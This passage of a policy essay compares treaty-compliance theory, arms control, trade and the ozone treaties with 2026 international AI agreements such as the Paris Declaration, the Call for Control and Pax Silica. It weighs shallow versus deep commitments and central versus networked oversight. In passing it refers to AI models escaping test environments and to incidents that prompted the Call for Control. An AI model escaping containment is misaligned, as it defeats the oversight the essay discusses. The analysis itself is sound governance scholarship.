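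Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments mostly choose to sign treaties they can easily keep. They compared the Chayeses' reasoning to that of a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. She hears no more wrong notes in her district than in one that kept its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsing is pointless, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier pieces.

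They measured a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Larger tariff cuts increase what each country gains by complying, but they increase the gain from cheating faster. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side would answer a breach with two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

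If they are right, treaties without enforcement should mostly be shallow, and treaties should acquire penalties as they grow deeper. The arms control record fits the first prediction quite well. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the 1979 agreement left room for 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons. The treaties that ended the Cold War made much deeper cuts without formal penalties, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how much of the reduction the treaties caused.

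Trade fits the second prediction. Under the GATT, the post-war trade agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed on much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

Oil pollution at sea is the most instructive example for AI, because the subject stayed the same while the enforcement changed. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 they switched to an equipment rule that required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier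 to check, so the penalty doesn't fully explain the improvement.

One weakness of the argument is that an agreement's depth depends on an estimate of what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Another is that Downs and colleagues picked prominent cases to rebut a rival school and did not present them as typical. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, and that cooperation may well begin with undemanding agreements. But they claim that success with an undemanding agreement is very little evidence that a demanding one would hold.

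By this measure the AI agreements are shallow. Several of the companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had already published one, and the Paris Declaration's clause on evaluation lets developers continue as before. Full compliance would therefore be weak evidence that voluntary commitments work, though some people will probably cite it as evidence.

### Starting broad or starting small

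A group that wants to keep all its members has a reason to set easy terms. According to Downs and colleagues, Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a joint pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then got worse. The Network's decision to narrow its work to measurement is a milder example.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that starting with a few committed states and admitting others over time often leads to deeper cooperation than including every state from the start.

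In a hypothetical example, seven states have to choose how strict their joint oversight should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and they prefer levels of 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They can all begin together, or the three that want the strictest oversight can begin and admit the others one by one.

| Who starts | Votes needed to change the level | Level once all seven belong |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | Simple majority | 4 |
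| The three keenest | Simple majority | 4 |
| All seven | Three-quarters | 2 |
| The three keenest | Three-quarters | 7 |

Under a simple majority, starting small gains nothing lasting, because the four latecomers vote the level down once they have all joined. Under a three-quarters rule, any change needs six of the seven votes, so the latecomers cannot lower the founders' level of 7. Under that rule, a group that started with everyone could never get above 2. Starting small therefore works if the rules protect what the founders agreed, or if newcomers come to want more after joining. The latecomers also need a reason to accept a level of 7 when they would prefer 1, so staying outside has to put them at a disadvantage.

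The evidence on real organisations is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of the GATT and the WTO, found that both increased trade among their members most when they had the fewest members, and less as more countries joined. The countries keenest to trade may have joined first, which would produce a similar pattern. Gilligan (2004) argues that breadth and depth conflict only where all members must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set stricter obligations for some members than for others, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken the obligations of the rest.

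In AI, the most committed states are not the ones with the leading developers. A group of countries that build few frontier models could agree on very strict rules without affecting most of the models that worry them. To change that, they would have to make access to their markets depend on the rules, as the European Union already does under its AI Act.

### The forum in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They belong to Pax Silica, a group that Washington launched in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on suppliers that could put pressure on them, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

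The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, defines two things that the signatories will protect together: sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage, and the infrastructure that AI supply chains need, such as ports, power and data networks. The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security, and security and resilience. The declaration contains no clause on testing models or reporting incidents. It treats the danger as outsiders who might steal or disrupt AI, whereas the Call for Control responded to what the models themselves had done.

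American officials have been open about this difference. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, told an audience in June that the US government views danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security" (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)). At the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, he said one aim was to make American-led systems "the global default".

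The June gathering also produced a text on regulation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 governments signed. They "support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to champion" a pro-growth regulatory environment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which overstates it. A signatory could pass a strict testing law without breaking any promise in the statement, but it would have to explain the law to a partner whose chips and models it wants.

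That dependence makes the American forum attractive. At the G7 summit the same month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A government may therefore get access to the models by staying close to Washington, whereas joining the Call for Control gives it a say in an institution that may never exist.

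It is less clear whether cooperation is moving from one forum to the other. Six of the Network's nine member countries signed in San Francisco, but none of them left the Network. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the Call, and Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Declaration. The European Commission signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026) and still endorsed the Call in September. A News relayed a report that the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the San Francisco text. Pax Silica is also older than the Call, so Washington cannot have created it to draw governments away from the Call.

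Overlapping membership shows that governments see no contradiction between the two forums, but not which one their officials will spend time on. The working group on pro-innovation policy will provide better evidence. If a member cites that group's conclusions as a reason to refuse a common testing duty, the forum will have displaced wider oversight. Pax Silica may turn out to be too loose to have that effect. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault the initiative for being non-binding and unfocused, and for leaving out important countries such as Canada.

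A change of forum does not always weaken cooperation. In the 1980s the United States and other exporters of patented goods moved talks on intellectual property from a UN agency to the GATT to get rules they could enforce with trade penalties, and they succeeded. Pax Silica's members also have leverage, because they make many of the world's advanced chips. They could make secure testing a condition of access to those chips, but the San Francisco text suggests they are more likely to focus on protecting the technology from rivals.

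### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the best reason to doubt that weak agreements generally block strong ones. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliged its parties to cooperate in research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" against damage to the ozone layer. It contained no legally binding controls or targets, according to Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change (*Vienna Convention*). Thirty months later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which bound them to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century.

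Countries settled for the convention partly because a stronger deal had failed. The UN Environment Programme's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that officials were drafting a protocol on CFCs alongside the convention. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, which some of them had already done. The European Community wanted to limit production capacity, which its own producers were well below. Neither side would adopt the other's plan, so they signed the convention without a protocol.

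They also signed a resolution that kept the talks going. It set up a working group, planned a workshop to compare ways of controlling CFCs, and called for a conference to adopt a protocol, if possible in 1987. The test ban treaty of 1963 had also promised further talks but set no date.

The convention's research work then helped the negotiations. When negotiators met in December 1986, a committee of experts had given them summaries of the science and its policy implications, and the workshop had reviewed production, use and regulation, according to the UNEP record of the session. Delegates could argue about a common set of estimates. This contributed to spillover, but so did other factors. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments signed the convention, and DuPont endorsed international limits the next year. Several governments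 had also wanted cuts all along.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders depended more on a country's conduct than on its membership. The original clause, which UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces, gave members a year to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, but exempted any non-member that proved it met the limits. Duncan Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the measures were mainly meant to get as many countries as possible to join or to stop production from moving abroad.

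Downs and colleagues anticipated this counterexample. They cite economists who concluded that the 1987 protocol mostly wrote down reductions that producers were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This is a fair point about the original protocol, but it applies less easily to the later cuts. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. These cuts came through a procedure in the original protocol that required the parties to reassess the controls regularly in light of new science. The ozone regime's strongest case of spillover is therefore the step from Montreal to the phase-out, which began from a binding limit.

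| Feature | Ozone treaties | AI agreements by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Joint assessments fed the talks | Bengio's report and the UN panel |
| Mandate for something stronger | Working group, with 1987 as the target | A promise to explore whether a mechanism would help |
| What to limit | Tonnes of a few chemicals | No agreed measure of a dangerous model |
| Where the producers are | Mostly in countries that joined early | Mostly in the United States and China, which signed neither 2026 text |
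| Alternatives for producers | Substitutes in development | None; a delay may cost a developer its lead |
| Cost of staying outside | Trade bans | None |
| Position of the United States | Pressed for cuts | Rejects global control |

The AI agreements share only the first feature fully. The protocol took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan. No coalition on frontier models could cover a comparable share without the United States. Governments could easily copy the Vienna resolution, however. If the Paris signatories gave a working group a deadline and a subject, such as a duty to report escapes from test environments, negotiations would be less likely to stop at the declaration.

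### Whether wider authority is the right goal

Everything so far assumes that broader oversight would be an improvement. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, agrees with the Call's demands for testing and incident reporting but has doubts about the institution it proposes. He worries that governments will come to depend on companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He proposes building expertise in many countries and connecting it, much as Mitrany wanted separate agencies for separate tasks.

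Komaitis takes his model from the Internet, where one body writes technical standards, another coordinates domain names, regional registries allocate addresses, and none of them runs the whole. His best example is the security response to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the early Internet in 1988 by copying itself from machine to machine. The United States set up a response centre, and other countries, companies and universities then created their own teams. In 1990 the teams formed FIRST, a forum for exchanging information. For AI he proposes national and regional test centres that use common standards, are accredited and have controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might then find a risk that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

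Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, similarly think that no single body could keep up with the technology, and that many overlapping bodies would survive the failure of any one. They also expect coalitions to grow outward from a core. In military AI, for example, they think no wide agreement is possible until Washington and Beijing agree. If they are right, the lack of a central institution does not mean that the existing agreements have failed.

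The Internet is a poor comparison because the incentives differ. A company that ignores the Internet's technical standards cannot connect its equipment, so it follows them without an inspector. Members of FIRST could act on what they learned because each team could repair its own network. But an AI developer that skips a safety test may gain several weeks on its rivals, and an evaluator who finds a fault has to ask the developer to fix it. Downs and colleagues similarly distinguish agreements that everybody wants to keep once they exist from agreements that a party can gain by breaking. Kerry and colleagues themselves caution that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the Internet later.

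Roberts and colleagues are more critical of the existing arrangements, which they describe as a weak set of institutions that mostly work in isolation, with principles so vague that governments with opposite policies can endorse them. For example, the G20 members all support fairness in AI, yet China permits facial recognition that identifies people by ethnicity. Technical standards bodies are more productive, but companies have a large role in them and little to gain from strict protections. Still, Roberts and colleagues think rivalry between the great powers rules out a strong central body, so they too would build on the existing institutions, with better coordination and more resources.

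In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central body with fragmented governance. A central body would have more political weight and could stop governments from shopping around for the most lenient forum. But it might be slow, and combining strict rules with wide membership would be hard. They concluded that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

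Komaitis has a good answer to the objection that separate bodies cannot stop anything. The EU's AI Office is only one of many regulators, but it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. A world body with a US veto could do less. He has no equally good answer on verification. His centres would need access to unreleased models, and even Britain, whose testing institute is among the strongest in the world, had to lobby the White House to regain access. A centre in Nairobi would have the same problem and far less influence, even if it were well connected to the others.
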